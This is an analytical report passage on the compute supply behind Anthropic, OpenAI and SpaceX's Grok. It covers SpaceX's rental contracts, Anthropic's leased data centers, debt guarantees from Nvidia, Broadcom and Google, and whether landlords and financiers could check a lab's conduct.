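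xAI rents out a lot of capacity even though it had the least compute of the five large labs at the end of 2025. SpaceX told investors that it had enough for its own models as well, but the rental income is a simpler explanation for the decision. Anthropic's full rent under the first contracts was $3.75 billion a quarter, while SpaceX's AI business had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026.

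The terms have changed several times. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's original filing of May 20, and Bloomberg Government calculated the total in *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Long Yue of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn relayed a Reuters report on a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus. Cape Fear Advisors quotes the October terms from the public prospectus in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026).

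| Date of disclosure | Payments | Right to leave |
|---|---|---|
| May 20, 2026 | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, nearly $45 billion in total | Either side, on 90 days' notice |
| June 3, 2026 | The same | Either side, on 90 days' notice after an initial three months |
| September 2026 (draft) | Up to $84.5 billion, into 2029 | 90 days' notice for most of the deal |
| October 26, 2026 | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029; about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery | No exit before January and March 2027, then 90 days' notice |

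The three-month minimum in June may have been a correction rather than a new term. In late May, Musk had already described the deal as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice, which fits three fixed months followed by a notice period. He added, "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's."

The October terms are a much bigger commitment, and Anthropic expects the full capacity by December 2026. At the June price of about $3,850 per chip per month, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 800,000 chips, but Colossus 1 and the clusters SpaceX had described by June have only about 660,000. Anthropic must be paying more per chip, perhaps because the chips are newer, or using capacity SpaceX has added since, or both. It has probably become a major user of Colossus 2 as well as Colossus 1.

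SpaceX also signed a deal with Google in June, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*, and Long lists the startup Reflection AI as another customer. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, signed up for compute in April under an agreement that gave SpaceX an option to buy the company for $60 billion. SpaceX would have owed Cursor $10 billion in fees if it had ended the option agreement, but it decided to buy. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, lists the acquisition among the reasons for the AI segment's growth in the third quarter.

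Anthropic is nonetheless the most important customer. SpaceX reported that an unnamed "Customer B" accounted for 34.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue, or about $5 billion. Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, and the amount is consistent with Anthropic's rent, which was rising from $1.25 billion to $3.1 billion a month. If Bloomberg is right, Anthropic accounted for about two thirds of the AI segment's $7.6 billion in revenue.

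### Can SpaceX "reclaim the compute"?

Musk has said that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. If the contracts contain such a right, SpaceX, as the owner, would have explicit power to cut off a lab's compute on safety grounds.

The published terms contain no such condition. Either side can leave for any reason after the fixed period, and SpaceX told investors that it could reassign the capacity to its own projects if it needed to. SpaceX has not filed the contracts themselves, so they may include a separate clause about harm. Or Musk may have been describing how SpaceX could use its ordinary right to cancel.

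If he meant the right to cancel, that would be a slow way to respond to a dangerous system. Under the October terms, SpaceX can't give notice until January 2027 on one agreement and March on the other, so Anthropic would keep the capacity until early April and the end of May, respectively. SpaceX controls the buildings and could cut the power sooner, but it would risk breaking the contract unless a clause allows it.

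The decision would also lie with a competitor, SpaceX, which could profit from taking capacity away from Claude and giving it to Grok. Outsiders would struggle to tell a safety decision from a commercial one. SpaceX also has a strong financial reason not to act, because canceling would put about a third of its revenue at risk. It has argued that it could easily find other customers because advanced AI compute is so scarce. That seems plausible for 325,000 chips, but a tenant that pays $3.1 billion a month would be harder to replace.

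### A rival as landlord

The arrangement gives an outside company real power over Anthropic's operations. Anthropic has to load copies of Claude onto the servers that answer users' questions, so some copies now sit in buildings run by a direct competitor. Anthropic still owns its models and data under the contracts, but what SpaceX's staff could observe about the work depends on how the two companies divide the administration of the servers.

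Anthropic also depends heavily on this capacity. If Anthropic is Customer B, SpaceX received about half of the nearly $10 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. At full delivery, the SpaceX rent alone would be $9.3 billion a quarter. Cape Fear Advisors found in *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) that either side could end these contracts before the replacement capacity arrives. Anthropic could probably buy some substitutes, but it would be looking during the same shortage that makes SpaceX confident of finding new tenants.

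### Grok has no outside landlord

In June 2026, SpaceX was training its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2, in buildings it owned and on a cluster run by its own staff. OpenAI depends on Oracle and the site's owners at Abilene, but SpaceX has no such intermediary at Grok's main cluster. SpaceX tells investors that its approach eliminates "external bottlenecks".

Renting out capacity does not create an outside check on Grok either. Anthropic and Google are customers and have no say over what SpaceX runs on the rest of its chips. Their contracts also let SpaceX reclaim capacity. If it wanted far more compute for its own project, it could give Anthropic notice and take back hundreds of thousands of chips without building anything.

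Environmental regulators can restrict the turbines, and lenders or leasing companies may have rights if SpaceX stops paying, but none of them has a role in reviewing what SpaceX trains.

### What the stock market listing changed

SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, so it now has to publish quarterly results and describe serious risks to investors. Much of what the public knows about Colossus, including the size of each cluster and the first price for Anthropic, comes from SpaceX's filings for that sale.

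The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of public companies, can also ask questions, and on May 29 its staff asked SpaceX why it had not filed the Anthropic contracts. Companies normally don't have to file contracts made in the ordinary course of business, but they must file those on which their business substantially depends. SpaceX replied that it could easily rent the capacity to somebody else and that the 90-day exit was inconsistent with such dependence. It did not file the contracts.

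That argument has weakened. By October, neither side could give notice for months, and a single customer accounted for more than a third of SpaceX's revenue. Yet SpaceX had not named Anthropic in any filing since its final prospectus in June, according to Cape Fear Advisors. In its August report, SpaceX said only that its cloud contracts have an initial period of "a number of months". The exact dates became public because Anthropic had to describe the same deal while preparing its own share sale.

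Shareholders have little power to demand more. SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 82.4 percent of the votes after the share sale, enough to choose the whole board. He is also chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. Because one person holds most of the votes, Nasdaq's rules let SpaceX opt out of some governance requirements, and the company told investors it would do so.

The listing therefore made SpaceX's finances and contracts much easier to follow than xAI's had been. It revealed less about how the chips are used. Investors learned that Grok 5 was training at Colossus 2, but SpaceX's public description of its computing business does not list which jobs run there or which employees can start them.

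## Anthropic's facilities: from the Fluidstack plan to Anthropic Direct

Renting from SpaceX gave Anthropic a lot of capacity quickly, but SpaceX is a direct competitor. Anthropic had already begun another plan, in which companies that don't make AI models would build data centers for it. On November 12, 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion "investment" in American data centers with Fluidstack, a neocloud. The first sites would be in Texas and New York, and Fluidstack would design them around Anthropic's workloads and bring them online throughout 2026.

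The $50 billion "investment" Anthropic announced seems to have been mostly rent, although the word suggests that Anthropic would pay for construction. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had signed about $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub. These leases probably made up most of the $50 billion, though the similar totals could be a coincidence.

### What exists so far, and who owns it

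The one facility known to be running is probably a Fluidstack site, because Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus names Fluidstack USA I Inc. as a provider of development and operations services. It is unclear whether it is in Texas, New York or another state. The original schedule implied several openings in 2026, but there is little public evidence of the others.

Fluidstack may not own the buildings either. Sacra's *Fluidstack Anchors Anthropic Data Centers* describes its long-term hosting agreements with TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, three companies that moved into AI data centers from bitcoin mining. In a hosting agreement, one company provides the space and power and another installs its servers. Anthropic could therefore be two contracts away from the owner of a building, much as OpenAI is at Abilene.

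Anthropic's later deals have clearer owners. In July 2026 it signed a 20-year, $19 billion lease on a TeraWulf campus in Hawesville, Kentucky. The campus is to have up to 401 megawatts of IT power, and the first phase should open in the second half of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Anthropic потратит $19 млрд на аренду у TeraWulf ЦОД Jusitified Data* (2026). TeraWulf left a joint venture with Fluidstack at about the same time. Anthropic rents the Kentucky campus directly from the developer, as OpenAI does with SB Energy in Ohio.

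In August, the Australian financial group Macquarie announced a second deal, under which a company called Theseus Infrastructure would develop and operate US sites and lease them to Anthropic. Macquarie's funds own Theseus together with GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves. Anthropic neither owns nor funds these sites, as Dina (2026) stressed in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*. Dina added that Anthropic covers the local electricity bill, but Global Data Center Hub describes a narrower commitment to cover increases in consumers' electricity prices that Anthropic's data centers cause, including the cost of new grid equipment.

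There may be many more sites. Baltimore Star's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says* relayed a June report by The Information that Anthropic had signed more than a dozen preliminary leases in the United States. The TeraWulf and Theseus deals may have grown out of these leases. Also in June, *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) listed New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana as the reported destinations for Google chips that Anthropic was leasing. Smalera's publisher has a stake in Anthropic.

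Anthropic has also kept signing rental deals. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*, reported in August that Anthropic would pay Nscale $45 billion over six years for AI capacity at a campus in West Virginia. Nscale presumably supplies both the chips and the building, so this looks like a standard neocloud contract.

### How Anthropic Direct works

Under Anthropic Direct, partners provide and manage the buildings. Anthropic's stated strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments". Anthropic already uses accelerator chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and Global Data Center Hub suggests that a building leased today could take whichever are available when it is finished. The building's cooling and network design will probably narrow that choice.

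The two main press accounts differ on how Anthropic gets its chips. Forlini wrote that Anthropic leases its compute from the partners who manage the sites. Global Data Center Hub describes separate contracts, in which Anthropic leases the chips directly and pays others to host them.

The prices support the second account. TeraWulf's rent is about $2.4 million a year per megawatt of IT power. Anthropic's first contracts with SpaceX, which included the chips, cost more than ten times as much per megawatt. Part of the gap is a premium for short-term capacity, but it is hard to see how TeraWulf could include chips at that price.

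The $125.2 billion of lease payments that Forlini reported for Anthropic Direct is probably for chips, not buildings. The payments run for five years, the same length as Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom, while the Kentucky lease runs for 20. At Epoch AI's rate of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and network, $125.2 billion would pay for almost 5 gigawatts, although Google's chips may cost more or less.

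Forlini dates the start of these contracts to around September 30, 2026, which seems too late for the whole program. The first Direct facility was already operating by the October prospectus, and Anthropic signed the Kentucky lease in July. September 30 was the end of a financial quarter, so it is more likely the date when Anthropic counted its commitments.

### Why Anthropic wants it

Anthropic told investors that its main reason was to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are both its suppliers and its competitors. It also expects "long-term economic advantages" and said that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute.

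Anthropic made these statements while it was trying to sell shares, so it had a reason to present the program as a route to independence and lower costs. Its statements about signed contracts deserve more trust than its forecasts, because securities law penalizes material misstatements in a prospectus and outsiders can check some of the contracts against other companies' filings. TeraWulf, for example, recorded the Kentucky lease in its July filing, as capefearadvisors noted.

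Some evidence suggests that longer contracts save money. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments and told investors that it cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes this explanation from the first amendment to the prospectus. The comparison doesn't show that Direct is cheaper than a hyperscaler's cloud, because Anthropic could also sign a long contract with Amazon.

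The claim of independence is only partly convincing, because Google is still heavily involved. It designs many of the chips for the new sites and has discussed guaranteeing some of Anthropic's leases. It also backs Fluidstack, according to ServerNews' *Партнёр Anthropic — компания Fluidstack привлекла $830 млн с оценкой $7,5 млрд* (2026). Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion in the October 26 prospectus to $121.3 billion in the amendment a week later. Direct gives Anthropic another source of capacity while it continues to use the hyperscalers.

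### Who owns the chips and who administers the servers

Special-purpose vehicles own at least some of the chips. According to capefearadvisors, one borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google chips, which it leases to Anthropic. The trade site Forkast puts these vehicles' debt at $71 billion, so there is probably more than one. Broadcom guarantees much of the debt.

There is less evidence about who runs the servers. The Information reported that Anthropic planned to "operate" its own data centers, while Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that its partners would manage them. Both can be true if the partners run the building, power and cooling and Anthropic administers the servers. Particle News' *Anthropic signs 12 preliminary US datacenter leases totaling over 1 GW* reports a plan to operate the servers in-house and avoid the cloud providers' markup. This supports that reading, but only weakly,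 because Particle News is a news aggregator.

Anthropic and Fluidstack have not published the terms that would show who operates the clusters. Fluidstack's "operations services" could cover only the building, but Sacra expects the company to expand its control over cluster software. Its staff may well repair servers at Anthropic's sites, and they could handle some routine administration too. Anthropic probably controls the scheduler, since it already has its own software for assigning jobs across its suppliers. If so, Anthropic is the cluster operator and Fluidstack is a contractor.

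### Making sense of the totals

Anthropic spent $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of 2026, enough to build about 13 megawatts of data center at Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt. By June 30 it had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. This is future rent rather than money already spent, for capacity that becomes available between 2026 and 2028, and it probably covers chips as well as buildings. Under US accounting rules, a lease like this goes on the tenant's balance sheet only when the tenant can start using the property.

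Anthropic left its overall total blank in the October prospectus, so reporters added up different parts. Forlini did this, as did Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* and Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Vaughan gives an undated figure for leases in *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint*. Anthropic gave its own total in the first amendment on November 2 and raised it in another on November 10, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) describes.

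| Amount | What it covers | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| $321.4 billion | Leases signed but not begun | June 30, 2026 | Global Data Center Hub |
| $265.6 billion | Fixed or minimum purchase commitments | June 30, 2026 | Global Data Center Hub |
| About $245 billion | Minimum obligations in new or amended agreements | After June 30, 2026 | Global Data Center Hub |
| $125–150 billion | Estimated cost of Google chip capacity for 2028–2031 | October 26 prospectus | Global Data Center Hub |
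| $417 billion | Compute deals lasting one to 20 years | Given as December 31, 2025 | Forlini |
| $542–567 billion | The $417 billion plus the $125–150 billion | October 26 prospectus | Forlini |
| At least $475 billion | Cloud purchases | October 26 prospectus | Kahn |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus chip leases | October 26 prospectus | Kahn |
| Roughly $800 billion | All compute commitments | October 26 prospectus | Mowshowitz |
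| $530 billion | Data center leasing deals | Undated | Vaughan |
| $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases signed as of and after September 30 | November 2 amendment | Rijo |
| $900.9 billion | Purchase and lease obligations | November 10 amendment | EconoTimes |

The date given for the $417 billion is almost certainly wrong, because Anthropic had only about $105 billion of such obligations at the end of 2025, made up of $54.6 billion in purchase commitments and $50.2 billion in leases that had not yet begun. The $417 billion has the same range of terms as the purchase commitments in June, so it may be a later count of them, but it leaves out at least some of the leases. Leaving out leases would explain why Forlini's total is so much lower than Kahn's or Mowshowitz's.

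The $125.2 billion for five-year leases that Anthropic has signed as part of Direct is separate from the estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for Google chip capacity later in the decade. Anthropic leaves that estimate out of its table of commitments.

Global Data Center Hub warns that the measures in the prospectus overlap, so readers can't add them together. The $900.9 billion is the best figure for everything Anthropic has promised to pay, but it covers far more than Direct, including ordinary cloud contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. No published figure gives the full cost of the Direct sites alone.

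Most of Anthropic's commitments aren't due soon. The company expected to owe $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. On November 18, Anthropic (2026) priced its share sale at $83, which would raise about $79 billion before fees, slightly more than the first year's payments. Anthropic's ability to make the later payments depends on growth. In December 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. Its commitments have grown more than eightfold since the end of that year, so his reassurance may be out of date.

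Anthropic expects to spend more on its own equipment and appears to have started. *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) says that the company has taken over orders for 1.7 gigawatts of Caterpillar generators from OnePWR, a Texas company. The deal is worth about seven times Anthropic's capital spending for the first half of the year. If Anthropic keeps the generators, it will own part of the power supply at sites where it owns neither the building nor most of the chips.

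### How Direct differs from Amazon's Project Rainier

Like Project Rainier, the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic, Direct gives Anthropic large sites planned around its needs. But Amazon fills most of the roles at Rainier, while Direct divides them among several companies.

| Role | Project Rainier | Anthropic Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Site owner | Amazon | Landlords such as TeraWulf and Theseus |
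| Site operator | Amazon | Fluidstack, Theseus or another contractor |
| Chip owner | Amazon | Leasing companies, at least for some Google chips |
| Cluster operator | Amazon, perhaps with Anthropic | Probably Anthropic |
| User | Anthropic, alone or nearly so | Anthropic |

Amazon sells its own AI models, so if it wanted the capacity at Rainier back when a contract ended, it could use the chips for its own products or its other cloud customers. TeraWulf has no model to train, and though it could rent the Kentucky building to someone else, the new tenant would have to bring its own chips.

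Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic, but its influence probably comes more from contracts and hardware than from votes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, describes a class of shares that carry almost no voting rights and belong mainly to "strategic business partners".

Anthropic has more leverage over its new partners than over Amazon. Investors valued Fluidstack at $7.5 billion in July 2026, less than 1 percent of Anthropic's valuation of roughly $965 billion shortly before. Amazon would not want to lose Anthropic as a customer but could withstand it, while the loss could threaten Fluidstack's whole business. Fluidstack is therefore in a much weaker position to refuse a request or insist on conditions.

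Anthropic takes on more risk in return. Some of its power and data center contracts last 20 years, with prices that rise annually. Some of them require it to pay for capacity it doesn't use and to bear the full cost of fuel, with no cap. The chip leases run for only five years, so Anthropic will have to fill the same buildings with new chips several times or keep paying for empty ones. Amazon has many other customers who could use Rainier if Anthropic needed less of it. At a Direct site, Anthropic would have to find a subtenant itself or persuade the landlord to release it from the lease.

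## Who finances the sites and who can take them back

OpenAI and Anthropic have secured sites that cost tens of billions of dollars because other companies borrow most of the money against the labs' promise to pay rent. If a lab stops paying, its landlords, lenders and guarantors have rights over the building or the chips. They might therefore be able to restrain a lab, much as a cloud company could by withdrawing its service.

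### How a lab gets a site without buying it

A full deal has four steps:

1. The lab, or a neocloud working for it, signs a lease of ten to 20 years on a building that the developer has yet to finish.
2. The developer sets up a project company to own the building. This company borrows the construction money from banks, insurers or investment funds, and offers the building and the future rent as security.
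3. A stronger company provides a backstop, a promise to cover some of the losses if the tenant stops paying.
4. A special-purpose vehicle borrows money to buy the chips and leases them to the lab, with the chips as security.

The lab then pays rent on both the building and the chips.

The backstop makes up for the labs' short credit histories. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains that lenders have little evidence of how Anthropic would cope with a change in technology, competition or regulation, so they would normally charge it more. A large supplier has a longer record and steadier income, and it profits when the lab installs more of its chips. In Ohio, SB Energy, OpenAI's landlord, agreed to sign the PORTS-Pike leases "if and only if" Nvidia guaranteed them.

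### Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio

Nvidia (2026) filed the standard form of its PORTS-Pike guarantee with its August quarterly report, with some terms blacked out. The guarantee covers the first 4.25 gigawatts, in nine phases, and caps Nvidia's total liability at $105 billion. Nvidia also has an option to support about 3.8 gigawatts more, and it agreed to buy $1.5 billion of SB Energy's shares.

The guarantee applies if OpenAI becomes insolvent or fails to pay certain costs under the lease, and SB Energy has the right to end the lease and intends to use it. SB Energy must then notify Nvidia, which has a period of unpublished length to check the claim. Nvidia can choose to:

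- take over the lease, or name another company to do so
- have SB Energy look for a new tenant
- have SB Energy put the property up for sale
- let the lease end
- put off the decision for up to a year while it pays some of the costs

If a new tenant or buyer pays less than a guaranteed minimum value, Nvidia makes up the difference. For example, if SB Energy sold a phase with a guaranteed value of $12 billion for $7 billion, Nvidia would owe roughly $5 billion. The guaranteed values decline over the 20 years, but neither their schedule nor the exact formula has been published. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) argues that the schedule matters more than the $105 billion cap because it determines how much Nvidia would actually lose.

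The cap is higher than the cost of the buildings because the guarantee also covers power and transmission costs. SB Energy estimates that the buildings cost about $20 billion per gigawatt, or some $84 billion for 4.25 gigawatts. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* describes the guarantee as a promise about the value of the property. That is mostly right, but Nvidia may also have to pay some lease and power costs while it decides what to do.

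Nvidia does not take on the construction risk. Each guarantee starts only when the lease begins, and Nvidia expects the first phase in its fiscal year 2029, which starts in early 2028. Nvidia also does not have to cover a loss in value until the building meets the agreed conditions for service. SB Energy and its lenders bear the risk of delays before then. The guarantee ends early if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating, but the required rating is unpublished.

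Nvidia could probably afford the maximum payment, since it earned $118 billion in the first half of its fiscal year. But its investors had worried about a larger commitment. According to Fortune's *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in 145 billion lower* (2026), Nvidia had considered guaranteeing about $250 billion. Before this deal, its guarantees for data center leases totaled at most $3.5 billion.

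OpenAI has promised to repay anything Nvidia pays out. State of AI points out that this promise would come due just when OpenAI had failed to pay its rent, so it may be worth little. Nvidia expects it could find another tenant because so many companies use its chips. Microsoft's quick move to take over the Abilene expansion supports this view, but demand for data centers was strong at the time. If OpenAI failed in a wider slump, SB Energy would be looking for a tenant for several gigawatts in rural Ohio while other labs were also cutting back.

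### Broadcom's guarantee for Anthropic's chips

The vehicle that leases Google-designed chips to Anthropic is called AI XPV Platform. Apollo (2026), an investment firm, announced it in June with Broadcom and Blackstone. The lease runs for five years and covers more than a gigawatt of chips, which Broadcom helps to develop and supply. Investors committed $34.5 billion of debt, split into groups that the vehicle repays in order:

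| Debt | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (senior) | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Yes |
| A2 (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. According to Webull, Broadcom put its maximum exposure at $29 billion in its quarterly report. Suppose Anthropic stopped paying when the vehicle owed the full $34.5 billion. If the chips sold for $32 billion, the senior lenders would get back their $30 billion, the junior lenders would get $2 billion and Broadcom would pay nothing. If the chips sold for only $15 billion, Broadcom would have to pay the senior lenders about $15 billion and the junior lenders would get nothing.

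The vehicle will probably never owe the full amount at once, because lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the chips arrive, and Anthropic's rent pays down the debt.

Broadcom's guarantee makes the financing cheaper. The A2 lenders accept an interest rate 2.75 percentage points lower than the B lenders do, which saves about $660 million a year on $24 billion of debt. Epoch AI treats this gap as the most the guarantee could be worth, because the A2 lenders are also repaid first. The B lenders took on Anthropic's credit risk without any help from Broadcom.

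More of these deals are likely, as Broadcom and its partners want the platform to finance more than 20 gigawatts for frontier labs through 2028. Newsquawk's *Broadcom (AVGO) reportedly backs a USD 35bln AI chip order* cites an estimate that Broadcom could guarantee deals for a combined $700 billion of chips, though each guarantee would cover only part of the price. The credit rating firm S&P called the first guarantee a "debt-like obligation" for Broadcom.

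These arrangements are easy to miss in company filings. As capefearadvisors noticed, Broadcom calls Anthropic only "a customer" in the filed guarantee, although its press release names the company.

### Google's guarantees for the buildings

Google helps to finance the buildings that Fluidstack rents for Anthropic. Epoch AI found five sites where project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion:

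| Site | Developer | IT power | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion |
| Abernathy | Joint venture with Fluidstack | 168 MW | $1.3 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.3 billion |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion |

The debt comes to about $10.6 billion per gigawatt, close to Epoch AI's standard estimate of $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. Lenders may therefore be paying for most of the construction.

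Google's support differs from site to site. At Lake Mariner, Fluidstack has a ten-year lease with options to extend it twice. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a payment that goes toward the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares. The debt still carries 7.75 percent interest, perhaps because Google's support starts only when the lease does and doesn't cover construction delays.

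Fluidstack would be most likely to miss its rent if Anthropic had stopped paying Fluidstack. Google's guarantee is then indirectly a bet on Anthropic.

### Oracle's funding for OpenAI

At Abilene, Oracle does much of what a guarantor does at other sites. It signed the lease, so the building's owners and their lenders depend on Oracle's credit, and Oracle would still owe rent if OpenAI stopped paying for the chips. The security of OpenAI's computing supply therefore depends partly on Oracle's finances.

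On November 20, 2026, Oracle said it had all the money it needed to fulfill its OpenAI contract, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract*. Earlier that month it had raised about $9.9 billion in shares and $10 billion in bonds, roughly using up the $20 billion it planned to raise from the markets through its fiscal year 2030. The bonds pay between 7 and 8.65 percent, more than Anthropic's chip vehicle pays on the debt Broadcom supports, although some of Oracle's bonds run until 2046.

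This $20 billion can cover only a small part of the project. OpenAI and Oracle have planned more than 5 gigawatts. The servers and network alone would cost roughly $90 billion to $130 billion at Epoch AI's standard rate, depending on whether the 5 gigawatts means IT power or total power. Oracle has already paid for some of this. For the rest, it relies partly on supplier financing, advance payments from customers and hardware that customers provide. Oracle says the supplier financing is in place. But "fully funded" describes Oracle's ability to deliver, and doesn't guarantee that OpenAI will pay for 15 years.

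If OpenAI is among the customers that will provide hardware, it will have to buy or lease chips for some Oracle sites, as it probably will in Ohio.

### What each party knows and can do

Nvidia published its guarantee but not the lease it supports, and no loan or power contract for PORTS-Pike is public. The table therefore uses common US terms for the other parties, and individual contracts may differ.

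| Party | What it normally learns | What lets it act | What it can do | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Rent payments, the tenant's accounts, the condition of the building | Missed rent, insolvency or another breach of the lease | End the lease, evict the tenant, sue for unpaid rent | Days or weeks of notice for missed rent, often a month or more for other breaches |
| Lender | The borrower's accounts, construction progress, reports of defaults | Missed loan payments or broken loan conditions | Withhold money, demand early repayment, seize the building or chips | At the next payout for withholding money; months for a seizure |
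| Guarantor | The main contracts and notices of default | At PORTS-Pike, insolvency or unpaid costs | Pay what the tenant owes, take over the lease, or have the owner relet or sell | An unpublished checking period, then a delay of up to a year if it wants one |
| Chip supplier | Orders, deliveries and requests for support | Unpaid bills, breach of the sales contract or a legal ban | Withhold new chips, parts and support | Quickly for new deliveries; slowly, if at all, for installed chips |
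| Power company | Electricity use and expected demand | Unpaid bills, unsafe equipment or a grid emergency | Reduce or disconnect the supply | Minutes in an emergency; usually weeks for unpaid bills |

Bankruptcy would slow most of these parties down. US law automatically stops landlords and lenders from seizing a bankrupt company's property without the court's permission, and the company normally has months to decide which leases to keep. OpenAI's insolvency would let Nvidia act under its guarantee, but OpenAI wouldn't necessarily lose the building soon.

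Landlords normally have the most direct control over a site, but SB Energy has agreed to limits on its control. If OpenAI breaches the lease, SB Energy must tell Nvidia and give it time to fix the problem before ending the lease. The same applies to the contracts for electricity and transmission. An affiliate of SB Energy buys the electricity, so a supplier's dispute over an unpaid bill would be with that affiliate. OpenAI might therefore lose power even if it had made all its own payments.

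A lender's right to seize a data center gives it limited power over the lab using the building. The lender has usually lent to the landlord or to the company set up to own the chips, and a long-term tenant often gets a promise that it can stay if the lender takes over. SB Energy could default on its loans and lose the building while OpenAI went on using it. A lender can act faster during construction, when it can refuse to release the next part of the loan if the borrower has broken a condition.

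In Ohio, Nvidia is both guarantor and chip supplier. SB Energy must show Nvidia the leases and power contracts, and neither SB Energy nor OpenAI may amend them without Nvidia's written consent. The published terms don't entitle Nvidia to know what OpenAI runs on the chips.

A supplier has limited power over chips it has already sold. Nvidia tells investors that it has no physical control of its products after sale, and says its chips have no built-in vulnerabilities like those China's government has asked about. Nvidia can enter PORTS-Pike to remove any equipment it still owns there, but only on notice, during business hours and subject to OpenAI's rights under the lease. It could also refuse to sell OpenAI the next generation of chips. OpenAI would find it hard to use another supplier's chips instead, because the site must use Nvidia's technology for at least 20 years, with limited exceptions.

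### Are financiers a new check on the labs?

As the labs sign more leases, financiers could in theory replace hyperscalers as an outside check, because they have a lot of money at risk and some of them can take away a building or its chips. But hyperscalers still have a role. Google could become the tenant at Lake Mariner if Fluidstack defaults, and Anthropic would then depend on Google for that building.

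The larger problem is that financiers' rights mostly depend on payment and the value of the property. The published triggers for Nvidia's guarantee, for example, are unpaid costs and insolvency. An executive could misuse OpenAI's best model for months without triggering it, as long as OpenAI paid the rent. By contrast, a cloud company can usually suspend a customer that breaks its acceptable-use policy.

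The lease might allow SB Energy to act on other grounds. Commercial leases normally require the tenant to obey the law, and the guarantee refers to defaults other than missed payments. But such clauses mainly cover the use of the property, including fire safety and pollution, and it is unclear whether a court would apply one to the misuse of an AI model. The relevant part of OpenAI's lease is unpublished.

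SB Energy would also have a strong reason not to end the lease over misconduct while OpenAI was still paying. The published terms suggest that it could not then claim on Nvidia's guarantee, so it would lose its rent and still have to repay its lenders. A redacted clause could provide an exception.

A scandal could still affect the financiers indirectly, because a lab might miss its payments if customers left or a court imposed a large penalty. The financiers could then respond to the missed payments, probably long after the misconduct, and might hand the site to another tenant. That would not necessarily stop the people responsible, who could move the model to a different data center.

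One could object that leverage doesn't depend on what a contract is for. A company that can cut off computing capacity can make demands, and the lab may give in rather than test in court whether the company has the right to do so. This is most plausible when the company needs no reason to leave, as with SpaceX's 90-day right at Colossus. Nvidia has weaker leverage in Ohio. OpenAI and SB Energy will probably want to change their contracts over 20 years, and Nvidia could ask for something in return for its consent each time.

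A financier could use that leverage against misconduct only if it knew about the misconduct and was willing to lose money over it. Financial statements and construction reports would rarely reveal misconduct. The guarantors also profit when the labs use more chips and could owe billions if a dispute ended in default, so they have more reason to help a troubled lab keep paying than to cut it off.

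Financiers have the most leverage before they sign, when they can refuse with little loss. The labs will need many more such deals, so lenders and guarantors could ask for outside audits or a right to suspend the lease after serious misuse, as they already ask for insurance. Nvidia's published terms contain neither.

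## What the operator of a site can see of the work done there

Lenders and guarantors mostly learn about payments, contracts and defaults. The companies that run a site day to day get far more detailed information, some of it every second, because they need it to send bills, find failing machines and plan the power supply. They can often infer from these records what kind of work a lab is doing and roughly how much. They can't normally see what a model is learning or what the lab wants it for.

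*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest general account of what compute providers collect. It draws on interviews with six commercial providers in late 2023 and early 2024, and on the privacy policies of companies including Microsoft, CoreWeave and Fluidstack, each of which now supplies OpenAI or Anthropic. Practices may have changed, and a contract for a whole campus may differ from a standard cloud agreement.

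### What each role can observe

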